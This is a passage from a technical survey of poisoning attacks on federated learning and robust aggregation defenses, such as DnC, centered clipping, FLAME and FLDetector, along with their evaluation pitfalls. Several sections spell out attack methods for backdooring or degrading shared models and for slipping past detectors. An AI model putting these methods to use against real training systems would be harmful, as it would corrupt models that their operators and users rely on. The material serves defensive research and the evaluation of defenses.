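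A tailored attack that does less damage than a general one cannot be the worst possible attack on Bulyan. In each round, it uses the largest shift at which Bulyan keeps all the malicious updates, which may not be the shift that most damages the final model. Chance may also play a part, since each figure is an average of three training runs, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute a 3.9-point anomaly in another comparison to random variation between runs. A defender should still treat the loss under an adaptive attack as a minimum, since a better attack may exist.

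Keeping the rule secret reduced the damage more under some other rules. When attackers could not see the honest updates, not knowing the rule reduced the damage they did by about 13 points against Krum, 6 against the trimmed mean, 4 against Multi-Krum and nothing against the median. The largest reduction, 25 points, was for *adaptive federated averaging*, which discards updates whose angle to a weighted average is unusual. Min-Max and Min-Sum control distances, so they may be less suited to attacking a rule based on angles. Attackers who knew neither this rule nor the honest updates still did 22 points of damage.

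Hiding the honest clients' updates from the attackers also helped in some cases, mainly under Krum. Krum selects a single update, so the attackers need theirs to be chosen over every honest one, and knowing what the honest clients sent helps them do this. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from about 3,400 people, the loss under Krum fell from 30.0 to 2.9 points when the honest updates were hidden. Krum was still a poor choice, because on CIFAR10 attackers with only 5% of clients could reduce the model to random guessing.

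The attacks did less damage when the server sampled ten of the 50 clients in each round, because some rounds then included few malicious clients or none. The loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points.

More recent attacks use other information. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes malicious clients that use feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance between doing harm and blending in. Their attack success rate rose by an average of 47.07% against nine robust rules. A secret rule gives less protection if attackers can observe its effects. *XFED* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the malicious clients coordinate. Defenders often assume much stronger attackers when they test. For example, *ProDiGy* (2025), a defense based on the distances and differences between updates, assumes attackers who collude, know the rule and see every honest update.

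### DnC and the first attack on it

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then proposed a defense, *divide-and-conquer* (DnC), and attacked it with the same method. Malicious updates have to pull the average far in some direction to do much harm. When several clients pull the same way, the updates vary more along that direction than along others, and DnC searches for that direction.

The server picks 10,000 coordinates at random, since the calculation would be too expensive for a million, and subtracts the mean of the updates. It then finds the direction v in which the updates vary most and gives client i the score

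s(i) = ((Vᵢ − mean) · v)²

The server discards the highest-scoring updates, one for each malicious client it expects, and averages the rest. It can repeat the filtering with other random coordinates and keep only the updates that pass every time. Like the trimmed mean and Krum, DnC needs an estimate of the number of attackers.

DnC can catch a shift that distance-based rules miss. An honest update that varies independently by σ in each of the 10,000 coordinates lies about 100σ from the mean, but that distance is spread over thousands of directions, with only about σ in any one. A malicious update shifted by 0.25σ in every coordinate is 25σ from the mean, closer than the honest ones, but all of that distance lies along one line. By the paper's theorem, this kind of method can separate the two groups if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the attacker's share. At a share of 20%,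 that distance is 5.5σ.

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's adaptive attack on DnC, the attackers saw every honest update and knew everything about DnC except which coordinates it would pick. They searched for the largest γ at which DnC kept all their updates. On CIFAR10, this attack lowered DnC's accuracy by 6.1 points, while the attack tailored to Multi-Krum, the best earlier rule, lowered that rule's accuracy by 36.8 points. Attacks designed for other defenses lowered DnC's accuracy by at most 4.3 points, so a test without the adaptive attack would have missed about 30% of the loss.

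That result depends on clients with similar data. FEMNIST gives each client one person's handwriting, so honest updates differ in many directions and the line of greatest variation may be unrelated to an attack. When the attackers could see the honest updates, Min-Sum cut accuracy under DnC from 86.6% to 7.3%, and the adaptive attack did almost as much damage. The worst loss was 12.7 points when they couldn't see them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried *resampling*, which averages random groups of updates before applying the rule to make them more alike. It raised that worst loss from 12.7 to 79.1 points. Averaging also spreads malicious material into more of the vectors that the rule receives.

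All of these attacks aimed to degrade the model. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) later tested DnC on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. DnC was fairly robust to several degradation attacks as long as malicious clients were a minority, but it was vulnerable to two backdoor attacks, 3DFed and Neurotoxin, which hide their changes in parts of the network that the main task hardly uses.

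### Hiding in the densest group

In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when clients' data differ, the most tightly packed group of honest updates often lies well to one side of the honest mean. They call this *gradient skew*. Robust rules tend to give more weight to tightly packed updates, so their output is already biased toward that group before any attack.

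The *STRIKE* attack hides malicious updates within a group of honest ones. With n clients, f of them malicious, it finds the n − 2f honest updates that lie furthest from the honest mean in the direction of the coordinate-wise median. It then places the f malicious updates among them, as far from the honest mean as the width of the group allows. The group now has n − f members, which is the number that a rule expecting f attackers would keep, so if the rule keeps the whole group, it discards only honest updates.

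The ten-client example from the previous section is an attack of this kind if the two fives are honest and the attackers send 0. A rule that removes the two most remote values then removes the fives and returns 0 instead of the honest clients' mean of 1.25. The malicious values don't stand out because six honest clients also send 0.

With 20% of clients malicious, STRIKE reduced accuracy under DnC on FEMNIST to 17.6%, compared with 75.4% under the best of six earlier attacks. Accuracy under Multi-Krum fell to 22.1%, compared with 62.1% under the best earlier attack. The coordinate-wise median was more robust than the other rules, with 55.2% accuracy under STRIKE and 58.4% under the best earlier attack. On CIFAR10, STRIKE was only slightly more effective against DnC than the best earlier attack, reducing accuracy to 59.2% rather than 60.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the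 updates were less skewed, and they expect the attack to be weaker when clients' data are alike.

STRIKE's advantage over the older attacks on FEMNIST may partly reflect its greater access to honest updates rather than its new design. STRIKE sees all the honest updates, whereas Liu and colleagues class Min-Max and Min-Sum as partial-knowledge attacks. In their tests, Min-Sum left DnC with 77.1% accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had reported about 75% for a Min-Sum attacker who could not see the honest updates, and 7.3% for one who could.

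Liu and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbor mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it before the aggregation rule runs. On a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, accuracy under STRIKE was 53.4% with DnC alone and 38.9% with mixing added. Mixing also lowered accuracy slightly when the rule was the median. Like resampling on FEMNIST, mixing was designed to handle differences among honest clients' data but made results worse under an attack that exploited those differences.

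### Newer clipping and filtering rules

By 2024, several newer defenses had done well against the attacks of 2021. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, attacked four of them:

- *FLAME* shortens long updates to the median length, groups updates by direction and averages the majority group.
- *MDAM* has clients send running averages of their gradients and keeps the n − f of these that lie closest together.
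- *FLDetector* predicts each client's update from earlier rounds and removes clients whose updates don't match the prediction.
- *Centered clipping* shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length τ.

Yang and colleagues attacked the first three with backdoors, running the 2021 search in reverse. An update trained to contain a backdoor usually lies too far from the honest ones, so the attackers move it toward the honest mean, stopping as soon as it satisfies the Min-Max limit to keep as much of the backdoor as possible. The table gives attack success rates for attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates, with 5%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious.

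| Defense | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 66%, 77%, 74% | 50%, 54%, 63% | 74%, 82%, 86% |
| MDAM | 1%, 1%, 45% | 8%, 43%, 80% | 24%, 47%, 78% |
| FLDetector | 86%, 99%, 100% | 25%, 72%, 84% | 48%, 63%, 73% |

Accuracy on normal images changed little. An existing backdoor attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded only 1% of the time against FLAME on Fashion-MNIST when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious. Testing only that attack would have made FLAME look secure.

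On Fashion-MNIST, MDAM withstood the new attack when the attacker's share was at most 10%. Even attackers who knew the rule and saw the honest updates succeeded at most 6% of the time, whatever weight the running averages gave to past gradients. At a 20% share, the same attackers succeeded 99% of the time with the standard setting. MDAM's protection was weaker on the other two datasets.

Centered clipping limits an update's length to a threshold τ but doesn't restrict its direction. If honest updates have length 1 and τ is 10, malicious clients with a 10% share can outweigh all the others, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. With τ at 10 and the same share of malicious clients, an attack that used knowledge of τ but not of the honest updates cut CIFAR10 accuracy from 66% to 14%. The tightest setting, τ = 0.1, resisted attacks much better on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 81% without an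 attack and at worst 73% with 20% of clients malicious. On CIFAR10, however, that setting kept the model from training properly, and accuracy reached only 12% even without an attack.

### Defenses that have held in part

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison and covers 13 defenses. It starts from the idea that every defense draws a boundary around the updates it trusts and rejects or gives less weight to those outside. The attackers estimate this boundary from the clients they control and the server's previous combined update. They then pick an update near the boundary and flip the signs of some coordinates. Each error is small but points in a similar direction in every round.

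Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 or more clients with differing data, and the server sampled 10% of them per round. They assume that attackers control less than half of the clients but don't give the exact share behind their main results, which makes the results hard to compare with other papers. The table shows the model's error rate under the boundary attack, followed by the highest error rate under any of six older attacks. RoseAgg is a 2024 rule that reduces the weight of suspicious updates.

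| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 49.3%, 4.2% | 43.2%, 31.2% | 84.6%, 57.2% |
| FLAME | 1.7%, 1.5% | 10.6%, 9.7% | 17.9%, 76.5% |
| RoseAgg | 1.9%, 1.3% | 12.2%, 48.6% | 19.9%, 43.6% |

DnC failed against the boundary attack, although it had lost only 6.1 points on CIFAR10 to its designers' own adaptive attack. FLAME and RoseAgg withstood the boundary attack on all three datasets. But FedPerturb, a 2023 attack that changes only a small number of parameters, had already broken FLAME on CIFAR10 and RoseAgg on Fashion-MNIST. FLAME had also failed against the backdoors of Yang and colleagues. A defense that survives the newest attack may therefore still fail against an older one.

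To address this uneven protection, Yue and colleagues combined defenses in two hybrids. In the first, the server applies several rules in every round, tests each resulting model on 100 examples of its own, and keeps the best one. The second needs no test examples and passes the results of several rules through a final filter. Across a range of attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, both hybrids kept the average loss well below ten points, even with 30% to 50% of clients malicious, and no single rule did as well overall. The hybrids also remained effective when two groups of attackers used different methods at once or when the attackers switched methods between rounds.

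Yue and colleagues then designed an attack for the hybrids, *TrapSetter*. The attackers estimate the next global model, search near it for a model with poor accuracy, and send updates that steer the server toward that model. The hybrids check for oversized updates, reversed signs and added noise, but the search relies on none of these. With at least 30% of clients malicious, TrapSetter lowered the accuracy of the hybrid with test examples by 5 to 15 points more than earlier attacks had. These attackers had access to all clients' data, which is a generous assumption. A larger set of test examples on the server reduced the damage, because the server then judged updates by their effect on the model as well as by their similarity to one another.

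## Attacks that work over many rounds

The z-based attack of Baruch and colleagues works because it pushes the model in nearly the same direction every round. Özfatura and colleagues tested this by reversing the push every other round. The malicious updates were as large as before, but training under the trimmed mean converged normally. In the unmodified attack, consecutive pushes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The attackers don't have to plan this, because the direction of the push depends on the spread among honest clients, which changes slowly during training.

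A server that judges each round separately cannot tell a push that the attackers will reverse from one that they will repeat.

### The limit on rules without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server cannot overcome this problem if it ignores which client sent which update. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all ignore it. The theorem gives the defense several advantages. All honest clients draw their data from one distribution, their gradients are right on average with a variance of at most σ², and the same clients are malicious in every round. The attackers, whose share is α, can see everything that honest clients compute. Under these conditions, there are simple training problems, each with a smooth error curve and a single minimum, on which the final error exceeds the minimum by at least the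 order of

ασ²/μ

where μ measures how sharply the error rises around the minimum. Longer training averages out ordinary noise but does not remove this excess.

The proof constructs two situations that such a server cannot tell apart. A simplified version extends the earlier example of ten clients who send eight zeros and two fives. The server now receives roughly that list in every round. In the first situation, all ten clients are honest and each has a one-in-five chance of sending a five, so the true mean is 1. In the second, honest clients always send zero and two attackers send the fives, so the true mean is 0. Collecting more rounds doesn't help, because the lists look the same in both situations. If the server knew which client sent each number, it could easily tell them apart after 100 rounds, because either every client would have sent about 20 fives or two clients would have sent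 them all.

The theorem requires at least 4(1 + ln T) attackers for T rounds, because the attackers have to match the random number of fives in each round. A hundred attackers are enough for billions of rounds, but the five in most of the paper's CIFAR10 experiments would be enough for only one. For small groups of clients, the evidence against rules without memory therefore comes from experiments.

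Memory helps only if clients keep the same identities from round to round. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the same bound applies to every rule, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which conflicts with the early proposal to send updates through an anonymizing network.

### Momentum and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy in two parts. In the first, *client momentum*, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If gᵢ is client i's new gradient, its message is

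aᵢ = (1 − β)gᵢ + β × (its previous message)

With β = 0.9 the message mostly reflects the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 the last hundred. If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation falls to about 23% of the original in the first case and 7% in the second. A push that always points the same way does not shrink, so it stands out unless the attackers make it smaller. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* reported this benefit from experiments, and Karimireddy and colleagues later added a proof.

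The clients store the averages, so the server doesn't have to track individual clients. But the analysis assumes that every client takes part in every round. A phone that the server selects once in several hundred rounds would send an average of gradients from outdated models.

The other part is *centered clipping*. The server starts from v, the combined result of the previous round, and computes the new result from m clients as

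v + (1/m) Σ (aᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖aᵢ − v‖)

A message within distance τ of v counts in full. If it is further away, the server shortens its difference from v to τ, so f attackers can contribute at most fτ/m to the change in one round. Every client keeps some influence, which matters even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits and stopped at about 75% accuracy, while centered clipping was unaffected.

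With both parts in place, the average squared length of the true gradient falls toward zero in proportion to

σ√((1/m + α)/T)

Attackers can slow training but cannot stop it from approaching a point where the gradient is zero. The guarantee for centered clipping holds when at most 10% of participants are attackers, and its constants are very loose. At 10%, the guarantee allows the result to be 20 times as far from the honest mean as two honest messages typically are from each other.

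In tests on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, centered clipping brought accuracy under the z-based attack close to that of training without attackers. However, that attack predated the defense and so was not adapted to it.

### The attack on the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack against centered clipping. The defense measures each message from the previous round's result, but older attacks place their messages near the current honest mean, which has usually moved since that round. This harmless movement takes up part of a malicious message's allowed length τ, and clipping shrinks the malicious part. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centered clipping seemed strong because of this mismatch.

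Their attack, *relocated orthogonal perturbation* (ROP), places the malicious messages close to the previous result, so that the attackers can use the whole clipping allowance for the attack. The server publishes the model after every round, so the attackers can calculate that result by dividing the difference between two consecutive models by the learning rate. They push at right angles to a direction based mainly on that result. Clipping limits length but not direction, so it doesn't remove the push. Momentum even helps the attackers, because it makes the result change slowly, so pushes at right angles to it also stay aligned from round to round. Each poisoned result then becomes the center for the next round of clipping.

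The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 under centered clipping with τ = 1. Five of 25 clients were malicious, and all clients had similar data.

| Attack | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 85.3% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Reversed honest mean (*Fall of Empires*) | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| z-based | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| ROP | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

With strong momentum, all the older attacks in the table left accuracy at about 85%, but ROP cut it to 49%. With β = 0.9, accuracy fell from 85.4% with one malicious client to 80.0% with two and 71.6% with three.

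Checking angles as well as distances would not have helped much. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, the malicious messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 to the previous result, compared with 0.07 for the honest ones, so the honest clients looked more suspicious by angle.

The main experiments assumed that attackers knew the honest updates, but a version of the attack that used only the previous round's result to aim its push was also quite effective. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) later combined a slowly accumulating push with larger changes to the network's most sensitive parameters. This attack did at least as much damage when attackers had only their own clients' data as when they could predict the honest gradients.

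The proposed fix for centered clipping, *sequential centered clipping*, makes it hard for an attacker to predict the center used to clip its message. The server sorts clients by how closely their messages align with the previous result and forms small groups that mix clients from different parts of the ranking. It clips one group's average, uses the outcome as the center for the next group, and repeats this until it has processed every group. With β = 0.9, accuracy under ROP on CIFAR10 returned nearly to its level without an attack. The method is weaker when several attackers land in one group, which can happen with the z-based attack. Özfatura and colleagues tested it against ROP and the older attacks, none of which targeted the new design. Before ROP, centered clipping had also been tested only against attacks that weren't designed for it.

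### A fixed direction for the whole of training

ROP's pushes stay aligned because the server's results change slowly. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces *PoisonedFL*, an attack that aligns its pushes deliberately. It gives every parameter a random sign at the start and keeps those signs until training ends. In every round, all malicious clients push each parameter in its assigned direction. The direction is unrelated to the data, but moving a model far enough in a random direction reduces its accuracy to that of random guessing.

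Xie and colleagues found that the malicious updates in older attacks partly cancel each other out across rounds. When they tested the attack of Fang and colleagues on MNIST under the trimmed mean, about 10% of the malicious update's coordinates changed sign from one round to the next during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

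PoisonedFL requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of honest updates. The attacker adds fake clients that have access only to the published models. They use the latest change in the model to estimate how large honest changes are in each coordinate. They also check whether their earlier updates affected the model by counting how many parameters have moved in their assigned direction over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, chance alone would give about 500,000 matches, with a standard deviation of 500. A count above roughly 501,200 is good evidence that the malicious updates are affecting the model. If the count is lower, the fake clients send smaller updates.

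By default, the attacker controlled one sixth of the clients (240 fake ones alongside 1,200 genuine ones), and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. The table gives error rates on CIFAR10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The FLTrust rule compares each update with one the server computes from a small clean dataset.

| Defense | No attack | Worst of seven older attacks | PoisonedFL |
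|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Five of the seven older attacks had access to every honest update, so the comparison favored them. With only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, PoisonedFL broke six of the eight defenses in the study, all but Multi-Krum and FLAME. FLAME also limited the error to 28.1% on a dataset of customer purchases, compared with 12.3% without an attack.

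Self-cancellation cannot fully explain why the older attacks did worse. The z-based attack barely raised the error rate in most of these tests, although Özfatura and colleagues had found its pushes almost parallel. Its shifts may have been too small. With 24 malicious clients among the 144 in an average round, the formula for z allows shifts of only about 0.23 standard deviations.

FLDetector does use memory, but PoisonedFL's updates are consistent over time, so they match its predictions. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a detector that flags clients whose updates are too consistent. It identified the fake clients accurately until the attackers reversed a small random share of the signs in their updates each round. Once they reversed about 8%, the detector found none of the fake clients, and the attack still ruined the model. The study did not test client momentum or centered clipping,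 so it does not show how well they would withstand PoisonedFL.

Fake clients are easy to add when anyone with a phone can join. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder to carry out among a few verified hospitals or banks.

### Feedback from the published model

*Chameleon Poisoning*, the attack in *Stealth by Conformity*, uses feedback to plant a backdoor. The attacker trains several small models on its own data, some with the backdoor and some without, and uses them to build a classifier that recognizes a backdoored model from its outputs. After each round, it applies the classifier to the new global model. If the backdoor seems missing, the attacker makes its next update more like the global model. If it seems present, the attacker puts more weight on the backdoor and less on camouflage.

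In the experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, all clients had similar data, and all took part in every round. Without camouflage, the backdoor succeeded at most 3.1% of the time against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. With Chameleon Poisoning, it succeeded 96% to 99.8% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 82% to 100% on CIFAR10. Against the median, Chameleon Poisoning lowered the success rate from 24% to 20% on Fashion-MNIST and raised it from 18% to 29% on CIFAR10. The median combines clients' updates one coordinate at a time, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular update had any effect. The 47-point average gain includes both very large gains and some close to zero.

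These gains cannot all come from feedback, because the baseline attack had no camouflage. A separate comparison gives some indication of what the classifier adds. When the attacker relied on how often the backdoor already worked instead of on the classifier, its updates got past the rules sooner, but it kept too much camouflage and did less harm.

The backdoor also took time to appear. After 50 rounds on CIFAR10, the attack success rate was 17% against Multi-Krum and 18% against Bulyan. After 100 rounds, it was 83% and 82%. A test that stopped after 50 rounds would have made both rules look fairly safe, and a single-round test would have shown almost nothing. By contrast, the attack by Fang and colleagues on MNIST caused high error early on, and the model recovered later. A defense therefore needs testing over the full length of training, with results recorded along the way.

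The server cannot keep the feedback secret, because clients need each new model to continue training. ROP's attackers use the published models to locate the center of clipping, while the other two attacks use them to judge whether earlier updates got through. A realistic test therefore gives the attacker every published model and lets it adjust after each one. A contributor to a lesson store may similarly be able to check whether its last lesson was added.

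## Why published tests misjudged the defenses

Many of the defenses that adaptive attacks broke had done well in the papers that introduced them. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Decoding FL Defenses*. They surveyed how 50 papers on federated learning defenses ran their tests and found six recurring pitfalls. They then retested three of the defenses under other conditions.

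| Pitfall | How common among the 50 papers | Effect on the defense's apparent strength |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% used only MNIST | Too strong |
| Similar data on all clients | About 50% | Too strong |
| Slow training method | About 40% | Too weak |
| Small groups of clients | Only 24% tested the setting with very many devices | Either way |
| Naive attacks | About 40% | Too strong |
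| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported results per client | Hides harm to some clients |

### How each pitfall distorts a result

The 30% figure for MNIST is doubtful, because in the survey's own classification six of the 50 papers used MNIST alone and about two thirds used it at all. Still, MNIST is an easy task, so testing only on it can make a defense look more robust than it is. Khan and colleagues gave attackers 20% of the clients and ran the attack of Fang and colleagues against the trimmed mean. Accuracy fell by at most two points on MNIST, but by about 50% on CIFAR10.

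Similar data on all clients helps a defense because it reduces the honest variance. Even papers that varied the data often varied it less than they seemed to. One common method, from Fang and colleagues, sorts clients into groups and gives each group a surplus of one class, so clients within a group still have nearly identical data. Another method draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ in how much data they have and in which classes, as they do in real collections. With the most uneven version of each split and no attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 84% with the first split and 86% with the second. When both splits faced the same attack, accuracy fell to 75% with the first and 59% with the second. The stronger attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered the 59% to 51%, so the choice of split mattered more here than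 the choice between two good attacks.

Slow training has the opposite effect. About 40% of the papers had clients send a single gradient per round, which takes many more rounds than having them train for several steps before sending an update. In the original study of FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, attackers had 2,000 such rounds on MNIST and lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With several local steps per round, Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it only to 96%. The slow method made the trimmed mean look weaker than necessary and left FedRecover more damage to repair.

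Tests on small groups of clients can exaggerate the threat from attackers. They usually give attackers 20% of the clients, which may be far more than anyone could control in a system with millions of phones. They can also make an unusable defense look practical. For example, FLDetector and FedRecover both need a steady record of each client's past updates, and a server cannot build one for phones that take part only a few times.

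The naive attacks in the survey include random noise, wrong labels and reversed signs, none of which is tailored to the defense. Khan and colleagues consider the choice of attack one of the most important parts of an evaluation.

Overall accuracy can hide how unevenly an attack's damage is spread. On FEMNIST, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%. Overall accuracy can also mislead when some classes are much more common than others. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of the ten CIFAR10 classes, the attacked model classified 48% of test images correctly, compared with 43% when the classes were balanced. But its accuracy averaged over the ten classes was only 27%, because it did much better on the one common class than on the others.

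### FLDetector and FedRecover under new tests

FLDetector predicts each client's updates, scores the client by how far its recent updates were from those predictions, sorts the clients into two groups, and removes the group with the higher scores. Khan and colleagues first made the task slightly harder by adding noise to images or labels. FLDetector still caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It caught none on FEMNIST, where honest updates differ more.

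They then designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients send the update that FLDetector predicts for them plus a deviation. The deviation is as long as the average gap between predicted and actual updates, so the clients' scores look ordinary. Some or all of the malicious clients escaped detection in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset, training method and attacker's share (5% to 20%). The table gives the results at 20%.

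| Dataset | Single gradient per round: malicious clients missed, honest clients removed | Several local steps per round: malicious clients missed, honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100%, 45% | 100%, 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30%, 62% | 100%, 6% |
| CIFAR10 | 33%, 35% | 67%, 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

On MNIST, FLDetector went from catching every malicious client to catching none under the adaptive attack. The FEMNIST results are little evidence of the adaptive attack's effect, because FLDetector had already missed every malicious client on that dataset.

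The honest clients that FLDetector removes matter as much as the malicious ones it misses. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, then at its error rates for MNIST and single gradients, FLDetector removes 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the attackers. This raises the attacker's share of the remaining clients from 20% to 31%. On Fashion-MNIST it removes 14 attackers but also about 50 honest clients, so the attacker's share falls only to about 16%. Reporting only the number of attackers caught would make the Fashion-MNIST result look like a success.

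These detection errors may do limited harm by themselves when an update stays close to its prediction, but other defenses rely on the detector. FedRecover, for example, starts after an operator has discovered an attack and removed the clients that a detector flagged. The server then uses its stored history to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent if the model had not been poisoned. It requests exact updates from them only in the first rounds, at regular intervals, at the end, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

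FedRecover worked well on easy tasks. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% for training without an attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10 it ended 11 and 19 points below training without an attack, because its estimates were less accurate. Khan and colleagues then gave FedRecover a detector that missed 30% of the malicious clients and removed 30% of the honest ones. On FEMNIST, recovery then raised accuracy only from the poisoned model's 66% to 67%.

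The original tests also lacked a simple comparison with retraining, in which an operator who knows which clients are honest discards the poisoned model and trains a new one with those clients. When both methods used the same number of exact updates, equivalent to 40 rounds, FedRecover reached about 76% and retraining about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes to store the history of 1,000 rounds on MNIST, one of the smallest tasks in the field.

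### Seventeen defenses under common conditions

Results from papers with different setups are hard to compare, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses. They used two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10), two kinds of client data (similar and differing across clients) and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight degradation attacks when clients sent one gradient per round.

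| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, differing data | CIFAR10, similar data | CIFAR10, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Bulyan | 69.8% | 44.6% | 64.5% | 43.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
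| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

When clients' data differed, Krum and Bulyan did worse than no defense on both datasets, and the trimmed mean did worse than no defense on MNIST. DnC and FLAME had been nearly perfect on MNIST with similar data, but DnC lost 29 points and FLAME lost 39. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defense exists for differing data. FLTrust came closest to being robust, but its server had a clean dataset from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage the other rules lack.

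The benchmark also supports the point about slow training. On CIFAR10, with data that differed between clients, Multi-Krum averaged 46.0% when clients sent single gradients and 71.5% when they trained for several steps per round.

Its results complicate the advice on naive attacks, because some simple attacks did more damage than subtler ones. On CIFAR10, models averaged 71.2% accuracy across defenses and settings without an attack. Random Gaussian noise lowered the average to 50.3%, and reversed signs lowered it to 54.2%. The attack of Fang and colleagues did about as much damage as the noise, at 50.5%, but Min-Max and Min-Sum left accuracy at 65.7% and the z-based attack left it at 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the z-based attack's small effect to the formula for z, which allowed only small shifts. The order was different on MNIST, where Gaussian noise did less damage than most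 of the subtler attacks. A thorough test therefore needs both crude and careful attacks, since a crude attack can break a defense built to stop careful ones.

This ranking of attacks is limited because the benchmark mainly used the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that targets Krum, and no one designed a new attack for each of the 17 defenses. For most of them, the benchmark was a large static test. That may be why DnC and FLAME rank so high, although later or more specific attacks defeated both. FLTrust ranked first, even though PoisonedFL had already broken it.

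Averaging results over attacks also makes defenses look stronger than they are, because a real attacker would pick the attack that works. Suppose CIFAR10 accuracy under a defense stays at 75% for seven attacks but falls to 10%, the level of random guessing, for the eighth. The defense's average is 66.9%, about the same as Multi-Krum's 67.1% when clients hold similar data and send single gradients, and well above the score for plain averaging of client updates.

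The defenses ranked differently again against backdoors. Averaged over seven attacks that aim at particular wrong answers, the attack success rate on MNIST was 19% under FLTrust, 22% under FLAME and 53% under DnC. On CIFAR10 it was 46% under FLTrust, 18% under FLAME and DnC, and 9% under Krum, which had been one of the weaker rules against degradation. An operator who chose a defense from its results on one dataset and one type of attack could easily choose badly.

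### How many clients an attacker can control

The criticisms so far imply that attacks in published tests were too weak, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the attackers had far too many clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which trains its Gboard phone keyboard by federated learning. Attack papers often assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, since it has about a billion installations.

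Their argument is mainly that controlling enough devices would be difficult and expensive. To send arbitrary updates, an attacker has to break into devices, keep control of them without detection, and adapt the malicious code whenever the app changes. At about $25 for a cheap phone, 250 million phones would cost over $6 billion, and an attacker with access to that many could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might be able to control that many phones, but could probably also tamper with the server, which no aggregation rule protects against.

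Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for an attacker to control the updates from at most 0.01% of devices. They allow 0.1% for attackers who can only corrupt the training data on a device, which requires less access. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server selected 25 to 50 per round. At these shares of compromised clients, no attack tested reduced accuracy under the robust rules by more than one point. *Norm-bounding*, which only shortens updates that exceed a fixed length, needs the least computation and did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, the strongest attack did not reduce accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and reduced it by less than five points under norm-bounding.

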